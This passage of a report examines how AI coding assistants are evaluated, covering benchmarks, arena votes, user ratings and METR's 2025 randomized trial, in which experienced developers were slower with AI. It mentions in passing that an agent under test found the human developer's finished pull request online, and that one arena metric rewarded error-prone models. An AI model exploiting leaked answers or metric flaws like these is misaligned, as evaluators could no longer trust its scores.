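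Chi and colleagues also made the comparison that was missing from Copilot Arena. Across 17 models, EDIT-Bench scores correlated at 0.32 with SWE-bench scores and at 0.24 with scores on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of editing exercises. Across 30 models, they correlated at 0.11 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking. None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. The paper prints p-values of 0.06 and 0.01 for the last two, but correlations that small in samples that size would give about 0.35 and 0.56. EDIT-Bench scores are also less precise than 540 problems would suggest, because a model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail its Russian translation too. With 109 independent problems, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Those 109 are a selected group, because the researchers could keep only requests whose results a test can check.

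### Star ratings for a coding agent

Users can judge a completion or a single edit in seconds, but an agent may work for many minutes before showing a result, which the user then often corrects and sends back. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied these longer interactions in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* People used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, through a website for their own work. Whenever the agent stopped, the chat window invited the user to rate its performance from one to five stars. The site randomly assigned a version of the agent to each new conversation, so the study was a field experiment with user satisfaction as the outcome.

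The study covers more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, but people rated only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in all, with an average of 4.07 stars. To make use of the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent uploaded code to the repository. For each version of the agent they computed

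estimated rating = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ is the weight given to the predictions. If the program predicts 4.0 stars for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones, and λ is 1, the estimate drops by 0.2 stars. A badly calibrated program does little harm because its errors affect both averages and largely cancel. The method does assume that rated and unrated sessions are alike. Users who gave ratings sent more messages than those who didn't, though the other features differed little.

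Chen and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40% on average. That is hard to reconcile with the predictions' correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which should narrow an interval by about 4%. This discrepancy affects the first result, that users were 5.9% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Real ratings alone gave an interval from −4.0% to 11.8%, which includes zero, and adding the predictions narrowed it to between 2.0% and 8.1%.

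In a second experiment, satisfaction was 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven benchmarks. Chen and colleagues grouped the sessions by type of task and compared each type with the most similar benchmark. Positive numbers mean GPT-5 did better.

| Type of task | Difference in user ratings | Difference in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated builds and checks | +24.1% | +28.9% |
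| Fixing issues (SWE-bench) | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Writing tests | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

The paper reports a negative correlation between the two columns, with a coefficient of −0.18 in its table and −0.11 in its text. The seven pairs of numbers give about +0.30, or about −0.35 without the first row, so the sign depends on a single type of task. Some of the ratings also come from groups of only about 35. These data can't settle whether benchmarks predict which tasks users will be happier with a model on.

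The overall result is stronger because it uses all the ratings and models were assigned at random. GPT-5 led on most of the benchmarks but left its users less satisfied. They also sent 32% fewer messages, which Chen and colleagues interpret as giving up, though people also send fewer messages when an agent needs less correction. The 16% drop in code uploads fits their interpretation better. GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting, so longer waits may have annoyed people. Like acceptance rates, satisfaction reflects opinion. It correlated only weakly (0.12) with whether code reached the repository, and the study did not measure how long the work took.

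### Coding arenas in 2026

Most of the newer arenas compare finished work by agents. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, launched Code Arena in November 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) and has since renamed itself Arena. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, a user asks for something like a text editor with a dark mode, and two anonymous models each build it as a working web page. The user tries both and votes, considering whether they work, how easy they are to use and how well they match the request. By 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 391,241 votes on 90 models. In July it added a ranking for complete applications, including the server side.

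Such votes are fairly reliable as opinions. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), an arena that also runs the code it shows, two experienced programmers judged 470 comparisons again and agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). Automated scoring can come close to this level of agreement. *WebCraftBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests web applications much as a software tester would, favoured the same application as human voters in 168 of 197 pairs (85%). Benchmarks and preferences can therefore agree well when both concern the same finished product. But building a new web page in a few minutes is very different from changing a large existing project, where people's preferences may differ.

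Arenas also differ in how they handle votes that pick no winner. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) has people play two browser games built by agents and lets them answer "tie" or "both bad", either of which counts as half a win for each side. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study that uses Code Arena's data, drops ties and keeps only comparisons in which the user spent between one and ten minutes on the web pages. Neither Copilot Arena's votes nor 3D GameDev Arena's half-wins can distinguish two excellent results from two poor ones.

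SWE-Agent-Arena gives two anonymous command-line agents the same task on existing code, in identical, separate environments, and asks users to vote. In January 2026, Cognition, the company that sells the Windsurf editor and the agent Devin, put an arena inside its own product. According to Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026), two anonymous agents worked side by side on the user's real task, and the user picked the better one. The work then continued from the chosen result, so a careless vote, unlike one on a website, could leave the user building on the worse result.

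Cognition let users vote as soon as the first of the two agents finished, if its work was good enough. Its *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in one week and some odd results, such as GPT-5.2 ranking higher at its low reasoning setting than at medium. Cognition attributes these results to users' preference for speed. The company had an interest in allowing early votes, since its own fast model also beat Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The ranking ended in June 2026. In the final table, Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 1,098 points and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 came last with 911. These are Elo points, which rescale Bradley–Terry strengths so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Opus would therefore win about 75% of votes against Grok.

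Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, doesn't use paired votes. It assigns each session one model at random and ranks models by whether the user marks the task as done, praises or complains about the result, and accepts the agent's corrections, and by how often the agent's commands fail. The method suits long jobs because users don't have to compare anything, but the results depend on how Arena defines each measure. Until September, the score for corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) acknowledges that this gave models that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit, and gave no credit to a model that was right the first time. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair, but as in the other arenas, nobody works without AI.

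## The METR trial of early 2025

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do part of their ordinary work with AI and part without it. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

### The developers and their projects

METR looked for participants through its own contacts, on Reddit, and among active contributors to popular GitHub projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and METR kept about 20 who knew their project well and had the time. Several then left for unrelated reasons, and METR excluded one for repeatedly using AI when the rules forbade it.

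The 16 who remained typically had more than ten years of experience as software engineers. On average they had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits, or recorded changes, to it. The projects included scikit-learn, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, and jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript. The average repository had 1.1 million lines of code. Most of these projects have strict standards for contributions, so a developer couldn't finish quickly by submitting sloppy code.

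### From a list of issues to a merged change

Each developer first listed at least ten real tasks, ideally taking two hours or less each. About half of the tasks in the trial were not yet on the project's list of issues, but all were changes the developers wanted to make. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI.

One issue came from stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing. Its sentence-splitting function treated every extra punctuation mark as a separate sentence, so "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" came out as three sentences. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The random draw then assigned the issue to the group without AI. The fix took 24 minutes and needed no more work after review.

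METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each issue, except for 25 early issues that it randomized by a different method. Excluding those 25 issues gives almost the same result, a 20% slowdown. Developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

On issues where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, the paid version of a code editor based on Visual Studio Code. Cursor has a chat window and an agent that can search the project, edit files and run commands. The models were mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so METR trained everyone in a 30-minute call. On the other issues, developers could search the web but could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete.

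Developers recorded their screens, which let METR check whether they followed the rules on AI use. In the recordings that METR examined closely, developers used AI on 3 of the 54 issues where it was forbidden. They didn't use it on about one in six of the issues where it was allowed.

The finished work went through the project's normal review. Developers recorded how long they worked before and after review, excluding time spent waiting for a reviewer. METR paid them $150 an hour. Hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry, but this was equally true with and without AI. Becker and colleagues rejected a bonus for each completed issue because it could have led developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

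### Why the list came first

Developers listed their tasks before learning whether they could use AI on each one, so random assignment alone determined which tasks fell into which group. If they had chosen tasks afterward, they might have saved large or tedious ones for the AI group or divided one task into several. A difference in time would then have reflected the tasks as well as the tool.

Developers wrote their forecasts before the draw, so the draw could not influence them, and METR could use them to measure how difficult each issue was.

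Even with a fixed list of issues, developers have some freedom, because an issue's description rarely settles exactly how much work to do and they can abandon an issue. They failed to finish 13 issues, 7 without AI and 6 with it, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the work turned out to be too hard. If they had dropped hard issues more often when AI was forbidden, AI would have looked slower than it was. Developers told METR that they did not drop issues because AI was forbidden, and the slowdown was 21% among developers who had none of the 13 unfinished issues.

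### How 34% became 19%

Issues took 34% longer on average when developers could use AI, but those issues happened to be somewhat harder, which distorts this unadjusted comparison. Developers had forecast that these issues would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. With so few issues, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28).

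Becker and colleagues therefore estimated the effect with a log-linear regression, which compares issues of similar forecast difficulty:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the issue and 0 otherwise. α sets the general level, and δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts. β is the remaining difference between the groups once the forecast is taken into account. A computer chooses the three numbers that make the squared errors as small as possible in total. A difference between two logarithms corresponds to a ratio between two times, so the change in completion time is

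e^β − 1

In the METR data β is about 0.172, and e^0.172 is 1.19, which gives the 19%.

As in the Google trial, using logarithms also gives very long tasks less weight. Suppose three issues take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and AI doubles the time for only the longest one. The ordinary average rises from 70 to 110 minutes, or 57%. The average on the log scale, converted back into minutes, rises from 60 to about 76, or 26%.

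The METR paper explains the drop from 34% to 19% by the difference in difficulty, but that is only part of the reason. Lijo (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Counting the Bandages* and separated the two steps.

| Method | Without the forecasts | Adjusted for the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of average times | 34% longer | 24% longer |
| Comparison of logarithms | 23% longer | 19% longer |

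Whichever step comes first removes about ten percentage points, and the other removes four or five.

The 19% describes the typical issue, while the 24% describes total hours. The two would agree if times were equally spread out in both groups, as METR's conversion from β assumes, but times varied more when developers could use AI. The 24% is therefore more relevant to someone paying for developers' hours, and it is also closer to the ratio of average times that METR set out to estimate. The 19% is less sensitive to a few issues that took unusually long, which matters in a trial of this size.

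### How certain the slowdown is

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with both a slowdown too small to notice and one twice the estimate.

Even this interval may be slightly too narrow, because the 246 issues came from only 16 people. Issues done by the same person tend to be similar, so they carry less information than 246 unrelated ones. Using a method meant for small numbers of participants, Lijo obtained an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. Lijo also calculated that a trial like METR's can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% increase would take around 1,350 issues. The data most likely reflect a slowdown, though its size is very uncertain, and they are much harder to reconcile with a large time saving for this group.

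The way METR measured time does not seem to explain the result. Developers reported their own hours, which could have been biased, but on the issues with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. Also, 27 issues had not been through review when the trial ended, so METR filled in the average time for work after review. When Becker and colleagues instead assumed an hour of such work for each of these issues in one group and none in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the extra hour.

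The average also doesn't show how results differed between developers or issues. METR estimated that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI and the rest were faster, though each person's estimate rests on very few issues. We can't tell what share of the issues AI helped with, because each issue was done only once. A developer who took three hours on an issue with AI might have taken two or four without it. Lijo calculated that the data are consistent with any share between about 3% and 82%.

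### What people expected and what they remembered

Before issues were randomly assigned, developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, METR asked each developer for one overall estimate of how much AI had changed their speed. Weighted by the number of issues each developer completed, these estimates averaged a 20% cut in time.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result while the trial was still running. It gave them a description of the design, the developers and the projects, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. The economists predicted 39% less time and the machine-learning experts 38% less, so both groups were further off than the developers.

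The developers could tell fairly well which issues would take long. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for those without it. Their error was mainly in expecting AI to save time. The published figures imply that issues without AI took about 100 minutes on average, close to the forecast of 106. Issues with AI took about 135 minutes, compared with a forecast of 87.

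*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts the error at 43 percentage points, from 24% less time to 19% more, and calculates that tasks took about 56% longer than developers expected. The average times above give almost the same figure. If anything, 43 points is slightly too low, because the 24% forecast is a ratio of average times and the measured 19% comes from logarithms. Using the ratio of averages for both gives at least 48 points.

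Developers had some sense of where AI would help. METR found no slowdown on issues where developers forecast time savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. A developer's hunch about which tasks suit AI may therefore be useful even when the predicted saving is far too large.

The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, which is harder to explain because they had recorded the times themselves. For a 20% cut to be right, the issues done with AI would have had to take nearly 170 minutes without it, far more than the 116 minutes the developers had forecast. But nobody had done the same issue both with and without AI, and METR asked for one overall impression, in some cases weeks after the last issue.

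In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt, one of the participants, says he was among those who estimated a gain of 20–30%. He suggests that people remember watching an agent build a working tool in seconds more vividly than the many small delays of checking and correcting its code. In his own work, Cursor's agent wrote one code-checking rule almost completely at the first attempt but got stuck on another, and he kept asking it to fix the bug when he would have done better to start again. His explanation for the mistaken estimates is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

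The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is better established than the slowdown. Even if the true slowdown were 2%, the bottom of METR's interval, the developers' later estimate would be off by 22 points. The researchers considered presenting only this gap because they thought it was more robust and more likely to hold elsewhere (METR, 2025). They decided to report the slowdown prominently as well, because they trusted the measurement and because leaving it in the background could have hidden a result in some tension with METR's own findings on the length of tasks AI can complete.

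People also judged the effect badly in the web-server trial of 2022, but in the opposite direction. Participants with Copilot estimated a gain of about 35%, while the measured reduction in time was 56%.

Surveys of developers may still lean towards positive results overall. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, found that positive results were most common when researchers asked about perceived productivity, while objective measures more often showed no effect or a negative one. The wording of survey questions may be part of the reason. GitHub's 2022 survey asked developers whether they agreed that Copilot made them more productive, so those it slowed down could only disagree, as could those for whom it made no difference.

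### What the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues say that their data do not support several conclusions, including that AI slows down most software developers. The 16 participants were experts on large, old projects, so they are not typical of the profession. The trial also provides no evidence about work outside software.

The trial also does not rule out that the AI of early 2025 could have saved these developers time if they had used it differently. Cursor generated fairly little text per request compared with what the models could do, and better instructions or a model trained further on the particular project might have helped. People with far more practice might also have done better. In the original data, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. But a second participant, who was slower with AI, later told METR that he had misreported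 his experience and actually had over 100 hours. Including him reduces the estimated time saving for this experienced group from about 25% to roughly zero.

Developers worked on most of the issues in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects, and METR began a second trial in August 2025 to test this. Becker and colleagues also considered their result compatible with large time savings, even in early 2025, on small new projects or for developers working in unfamiliar code.

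## Why developers in the METR trial were slower

The developers in METR's trial could stop using AI whenever it did not help, so in principle access to it should not have slowed them down. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, recalled that he first suspected a fault in the experiment. He and his colleagues then studied screen recordings, surveys and interviews, and examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown.

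### Where the time went

METR had people with programming knowledge label 128 of the recordings, which totaled 143 hours, or about 29% of the time developers worked in the trial. They recorded what the developer was doing and when, to within about ten seconds, using 27 labels such as reading code, running tests and writing a prompt. Becker and colleagues then dropped recordings in which the developer violated the rules on AI use, more than a tenth of the video was broken, or the length differed from the reported time by over 20%. That left 84 hours of recordings covering 74 issues, 44 on which developers could use AI and 30 on which they could not.

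When developers could use AI, they spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it instead, and were idle for a somewhat larger share. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took about 4%. If everything else had taken as long as before, these two activities would have made the issues take about 15% longer (100 ÷ 87 = 1.15). But AI also did some of the other work, so we can't determine from the recordings how much of the slowdown came from each activity.

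The labelled issues were also shorter than most, because the labellers started with short recordings. The 74 usable recordings averaged 68 minutes, compared with about two hours for all issues in the trial. If longer issues involve more AI code to check and repair, the 9% figure is too low for the whole trial.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible causes, unclear evidence on ten, and evidence against six. They call this analysis speculative and warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subsets of issues. If they split all 246 issues into halves, the slowdown would have to be about 39% in one and 2% in the other for the difference to be statistically significant, according to a rough calculation from their confidence interval. With 20 such comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

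The first likely cause is over-optimism. Developers thought the tool was helping, which could explain why they kept using it even though it slowed them down. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before he discarded the changes and did it himself. Quentin Anthony, another participant, described the same problem in Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR findings*. After half an hour of failed attempts, a developer has to choose between another half hour with the model and starting again by hand. Anthony recommends limiting such attempts to about ten minutes. METR measured the over-optimism well, but it only inferred from the forecasts that this made developers use AI too much.

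There is better evidence that familiarity with the code mattered. For about half of the issues, developers rated in advance how experienced they were with that type of task and how much documentation they would need. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on those they could do from memory. An expert may already know the solution, so explaining it to an AI can take longer than typing it. On unfamiliar work, AI can replace a long search. One developer had never written Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at points such as before a commit, and thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. Cursor saved Burckhardt a few minutes of reading the manual for jq, a command-line data tool he rarely uses.

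The size and complexity of the repositories probably mattered too, because a model working in a large project has more places to make a mistake. One developer had to find and remove odd changes that the AI had made elsewhere in the code. Another reported that the AI failed to apply its edits to a large file and began changing unrelated parts. The evidence is limited to comments like these and a comparison with earlier trials, in which AI saved time for people writing small programs. That comparison can't separate the effect of project size from that of the developers' familiarity with the project, because most of METR's participants worked on large projects they had known for years.

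Developers lose time on unreliable output even when they reject it, because they first have to read it and often test it. Those in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. Accepted code needed work too. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line, all of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes. In his talk, Becker suggested that a model might have to be right 95–99% of the time before developers could accept its work without much checking. METR did not measure this threshold, but if it is that high, a model could do well on a benchmark and still save its user little time.

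The last of the five factors is knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a certain line had to stay because it handled an unusual case in older data, but found this hard to explain to the model. Developers had to correct the result or add the missing knowledge to the prompt, and they often had to do this again in the next session.

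Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, used Cursor's agent to write tests. The project had many similar tests in neighbouring folders, but the agent did not pick up simple conventions, such as linking to the issue that each test covers. After he refined his instructions, it could write three or four good tests in a row. Then its output would go wrong, and he had to start a new session and paste the instructions in again. He had expected one batch of tests to take an hour, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes.

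Burckhardt, by contrast, found that Cursor followed stdlib's detailed coding standards impressively well and reliably fixed style errors. He thought agents could often do the first 80% of a task easily, but the rest, such as handling unusual cases and reusing existing code, still needed someone who understood the whole project. How well an assistant follows a project's conventions seems to depend on what they are, and perhaps on how clearly the existing code and automatic checks express them.

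### Causes without clear evidence

Most of the criticism concerns three of the ten unclear causes: the developers' skill with AI tools, overuse of AI because of the experiment, and the choice of participants. The other seven are in the table.

| Possible cause | METR's evidence |
|---|---|
| The tasks were unusual | Developers split large jobs into smaller ones, and the trial left out reviewing and design discussions. Small, clear tasks may suit AI, but they also suit experts. |
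| Developers did more on each issue with AI | They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time (p = 0.16). Those who said AI had led them to do more had a smaller slowdown. |
| Developers chose the order of their issues | They could have done issues without AI when they had more energy, but none reported this. |
| Developers preferred ease to speed | Some said AI made the work less effortful, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial. |
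| Pull requests were worse at first | Revisions after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that chance could explain. |
| AI responded slowly | Developers spent about 4% of their time waiting, and disagreed on whether it mattered. |
| Cursor did not get the best out of the models | It usually generated only a few thousand tokens, or fragments of words, but earlier trials that found time savings used similarly few. |

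Of these seven, the amount of work done on each issue matters most for interpreting the 19% slowdown. If developers used AI to add tests or improvements they would otherwise have skipped, some of the extra time went into extra work. One participant said he made some tedious changes only because he had AI. Others said they would have written the same thing either way, and longer code does not necessarily do more. METR could not determine from its data whether developers did more work with AI.

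The previous section covered several of the six unlikely causes, such as unfinished issues, broken rules, self-reported times and the choice of statistical method. An unfamiliar editor does not seem to be the reason, since the slowdown was 24% among developers who used similar editors with and without AI. The models were also not out of date by the standards of early 2025. In the usable recordings, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode on 25% of the issues where AI was allowed, its standard mode on 34%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%.

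### Can 16 developers show a slowdown?

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job?*, was unimpressed by the paper's many robustness checks. He wanted METR to publish a simple file listing each developer, condition and time so that others could run their own checks, as Lijo later did with the public data. Recht did not think METR's analysis was worse than other quantitative social science. But he concluded only that even expert developers are not great at predicting how long tasks will take, which overlooks that they mainly mispredicted the effect of AI.

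Burckhardt defends the sample because METR could compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. He also points out that the result would be extraordinarily unlikely if AI had cut the time by 40%, about what the outside experts predicted. By METR's figures, the estimate would then be more than eight standard errors from the true value, when even two would be unusual. This is a good argument against a large time saving, but it doesn't help distinguish a slowdown from no effect, because zero lies just outside METR's interval and just inside Lijo's.

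Results for individual developers are much less reliable. The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthony was one of four participants who were faster with AI, and that it cut his time by 38%. But METR's records include only ten issues for his project, GPT-NeoX, five with AI and five without. METR gave another participant a personal estimate ranging from 40% less time with AI to 200% more. With so little data per person, nobody can tell whether Anthony used AI better than the others or the issues he did with AI just happened to be easier.

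### Had they learned to use the tools?

The most common objection is that the developers did not yet know how to use AI well. The programmer Simon Willison noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor before the trial, and suggested the trial mainly measured the slowdown from learning it. He thinks AI tools take much longer to master than most people expect.

Becker and colleagues doubt that inexperience with AI tools explains the slowdown. One of them, Nate Rush, replied to Willison that participants in some earlier trials worked faster with AI tools despite having no more experience with them than METR's developers. Over 90% of METR's developers had reasonable experience of prompting language models, which outside reviewers considered the main skill until they heard the result. METR also told the experts who forecast the result about the developers' experience. It said that only 25% had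 used Cursor, well below the true figure, and the experts still predicted large time savings.

Rush's comparison with earlier trials is weak because some of them tested autocomplete, which takes less skill to use than an agent. The forecasts show that experts did not expect a steep learning curve, but those experts also mispredicted the trial's result. The trial's own data are more useful, and they show that the slowdown hardly changed when METR left out up to the first eight issues each developer did with AI. The slowdown was also similar for developers with and without prior Cursor experience, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of Cursor use.

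But fifty hours is little more than a working week. Rush agreed that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, and that the trial provides little evidence about them. Only two developers in the trial had more than 50 hours of experience, and one was faster with AI while the other was slower. Even a trial of very experienced users would be hard to interpret, because people who have relied on AI for years may have become slower without it. That would increase the measured time saving without making the AI any more useful.

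Denicola and Burckhardt, who both took part in the trial, doubt that inexperience mattered much, although neither had used agents much before. Denicola thought METR's short training was enough. He attributes the slowdown to large existing projects, the developers' expertise and unreliable AI, much as METR does. Their opinions are some evidence because they did the work, but participants misjudged how AI affected their own speed, so they may be wrong about the reasons as well.

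In his interview with Engineering Enablement, Anthony instead argued that the type of task matters more than the codebase or the team. He thinks models are well suited to documentation, tests and tidying up existing code, but much less suited to new and unusual functions. In his view, people enjoy seeing a dull task done in ten seconds and then try AI on work it can't do. This fits METR's finding that developers had some idea which issues suited AI. But Denicola had trouble with tests, which Anthony considers easy for AI, because they had to fit into jsdom, so both the task and the project seem to matter.

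### Did the trial change how they worked?

Several developers said that taking part in the trial sometimes led them to use AI when it was unproductive. Burckhardt admitted that he may have been too eager to use it, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor. But Anthony used AI about as much as usual.

After the trial, METR asked developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. The slowdown was somewhat larger in the last two groups, but Becker and colleagues do not consider the difference clear. Overuse may therefore explain part of the 19% slowdown. People also overuse AI outside experiments, when they try a new tool or their employer encourages them to use it.

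Burckhardt also objects that having to record their screens and track the time for each issue forced developers to watch the agent work instead of doing something else. He later switched to Claude Code, gave it tasks to do in the background, and reviewed the results. Denicola also worked on one task at a time. He wrote that to get the most output now, he would run agents on all nine of his AI issues at once and review each agent's code while the others worked.

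METR allowed developers to work on several issues at a time, though recording and timing each issue made this awkward. If developers had used all of the 4% of their time they spent waiting for something else, they would still have been about 14% slower, instead of 19%. Working in parallel could save more if it also reduced the time people spend supervising, but the trial could not measure that.

The recordings may also have made people work harder. Denicola said he did not get distracted because he knew someone might watch. Issues were recorded both with and without AI, but recording may have prevented more distraction on the AI issues, which had more pauses. Another participant said that outside the trial he often looked at social media while a prompt ran and stayed much longer than the prompt took. For someone like him, AI could slow ordinary work more than it slowed work in the trial.

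### Who and what the trial may have missed

Developers who rely heavily on AI may have stayed out of the trial because they didn't want to give it up for half of their work. Becker and colleagues added this possibility to their list of unclear causes when they revised the paper. Nobody had mentioned the concern during recruitment, but one participant later said he would probably not join another such study because of it. If the heaviest users stayed out, and they benefit most from AI, the 19% would overstate the slowdown among experienced open-source developers in general. The trial can't show how many stayed out, though refusals became a major problem in METR's second trial.

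Selection could also have affected the tasks. One participant kept important or daunting work off his list because he did not want to risk having to do it without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, on which he thought AI might have saved more time. Burckhardt suspected the opposite bias, since developers used to AI might have listed issues that suited it. Both kinds of selection affect how far the result applies to the rest of the developers' work, but neither makes the comparison between the two groups unfair.

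### What better models could change

Some of the causes were limitations of early-2025 AI. Denicola's agents got stuck on simple formatting errors, took a long time to find the right file, and could not coordinate changes across repositories. When he asked for features defined in web standards, the models often relied on outdated versions from their training. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly added a constant that is not in the current standard. Better models and harnesses can fix such problems. Burckhardt found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released after he had finished, followed instructions much better and could work longer without interruption, though they still made mistakes.

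Other causes come from expert work on mature code. A maintainer with years of experience can fix many issues quickly, so AI has less time to save. She also has to keep track of how the whole system works. Becker describes a job with two parts, A and B, where the AI does A faster than the developer but can't do B. If she needs to know how A was done before she can do B, delegating A may save no time, and doing both herself can be quicker. A better model would not give her that understanding, but it might be able to do B too.

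Unwritten knowledge is specific to a project, but developers can write some of it down for the AI. Denicola did not write permanent instructions for jsdom because he thought nine issues were too few to justify the effort. Someone who used agents there every day might decide otherwise. Over-optimism is a separate problem, because a better tool doesn't make people better judges of how much time it saves.

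Better models can therefore speed up even an expert on a mature project, though not on every issue. Suppose she could fix an issue alone in 30 minutes and spends 20 minutes using the AI. By the earlier break-even calculation, if the AI succeeds half the time, she needs 35 minutes on average, 17% longer than working alone. If it succeeds 90% of the time, she needs 23 minutes, or 23% less. But if she knows the code so well that the fix would take her only 15 minutes, even a perfect patch would slow her down, unless she trusted it enough to spend less time checking it.

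## August 2025–March 2026: would patches that pass the tests be merged?

Developers in METR's first trial could correct or discard whatever the AI wrote, so their completion times don't show how good the AI's unedited work was. In August 2025, METR reported on an agent that worked alone on some of the same issues. METR graded the agent's patches with the project's tests, as SWE-bench does, and then read them as a reviewer would.

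### Eighteen issues without a developer

METR's *Research Update* covers 18 issues from the trial, of which 15 are from stdlib and 3 are from Hypothesis, a library for testing Python programs. METR picked issues for which the human developer had written tests, starting with the shortest. Each issue had taken the developer between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average.

The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness. METR prepared a working copy of each project so that the agent didn't have to install anything, and hid the developer's tests from the agent. The agent had internet access, and in several runs it found the human developer's finished pull request on GitHub. METR discarded those runs. In the rest, the agent passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%.

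METR staff then took one random attempt at each of 15 issues and checked it for five kinds of problem. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
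| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other faults, such as brittle or long-winded code | 7 | 2 |

Every patch had at least three of these problems. Except for faults in the main function, the problems were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed, though four patches are too few for a close comparison. The sample is also too small to show that such an agent never produces mergeable work. Even if 18% of its patches were mergeable, a set of 15 would contain none about one time in twenty.

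Both projects are large and have strict standards, so the same agent might do better elsewhere. The instructions may also have mattered, because METR told the agent to run the project's formatting checks and test its solution but didn't mention documentation. METR acknowledges that a more elaborate harness, or a prompt with good examples from each project, might have closed some of the gap.

### The grapheme-cluster task

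One stdlib issue called for a function that extracts part of a text by counting grapheme clusters. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as a single character, although a computer may store it as several. The emoji of a family of four, for example, consists of four emoji of people joined by invisible characters. JavaScript's built-in function can split such an emoji, and the new function had to keep it whole.

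The human developer wrote 26 tests for ten kinds of input, including emoji with different skin tones, Hindi and Chinese text, and positions counted from the end. The agent's function passed all of them, so an automated grader would have counted the issue as resolved. METR judged that the function worked just like the human version. But the agent had written its own code to count the clusters, although stdlib already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary checks of the input types. The pull request also lacked adequate tests and documentation and broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

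### Could an unmergeable patch still save time?

A patch with faults is still useful if repairing it takes less time than writing the change from scratch. METR estimated that the 15 patches would take an average of 42 minutes each to repair. The developers had needed 78 minutes on average to do the issues themselves, which gives

time left for using the AI = 78 − 42 = 36 minutes

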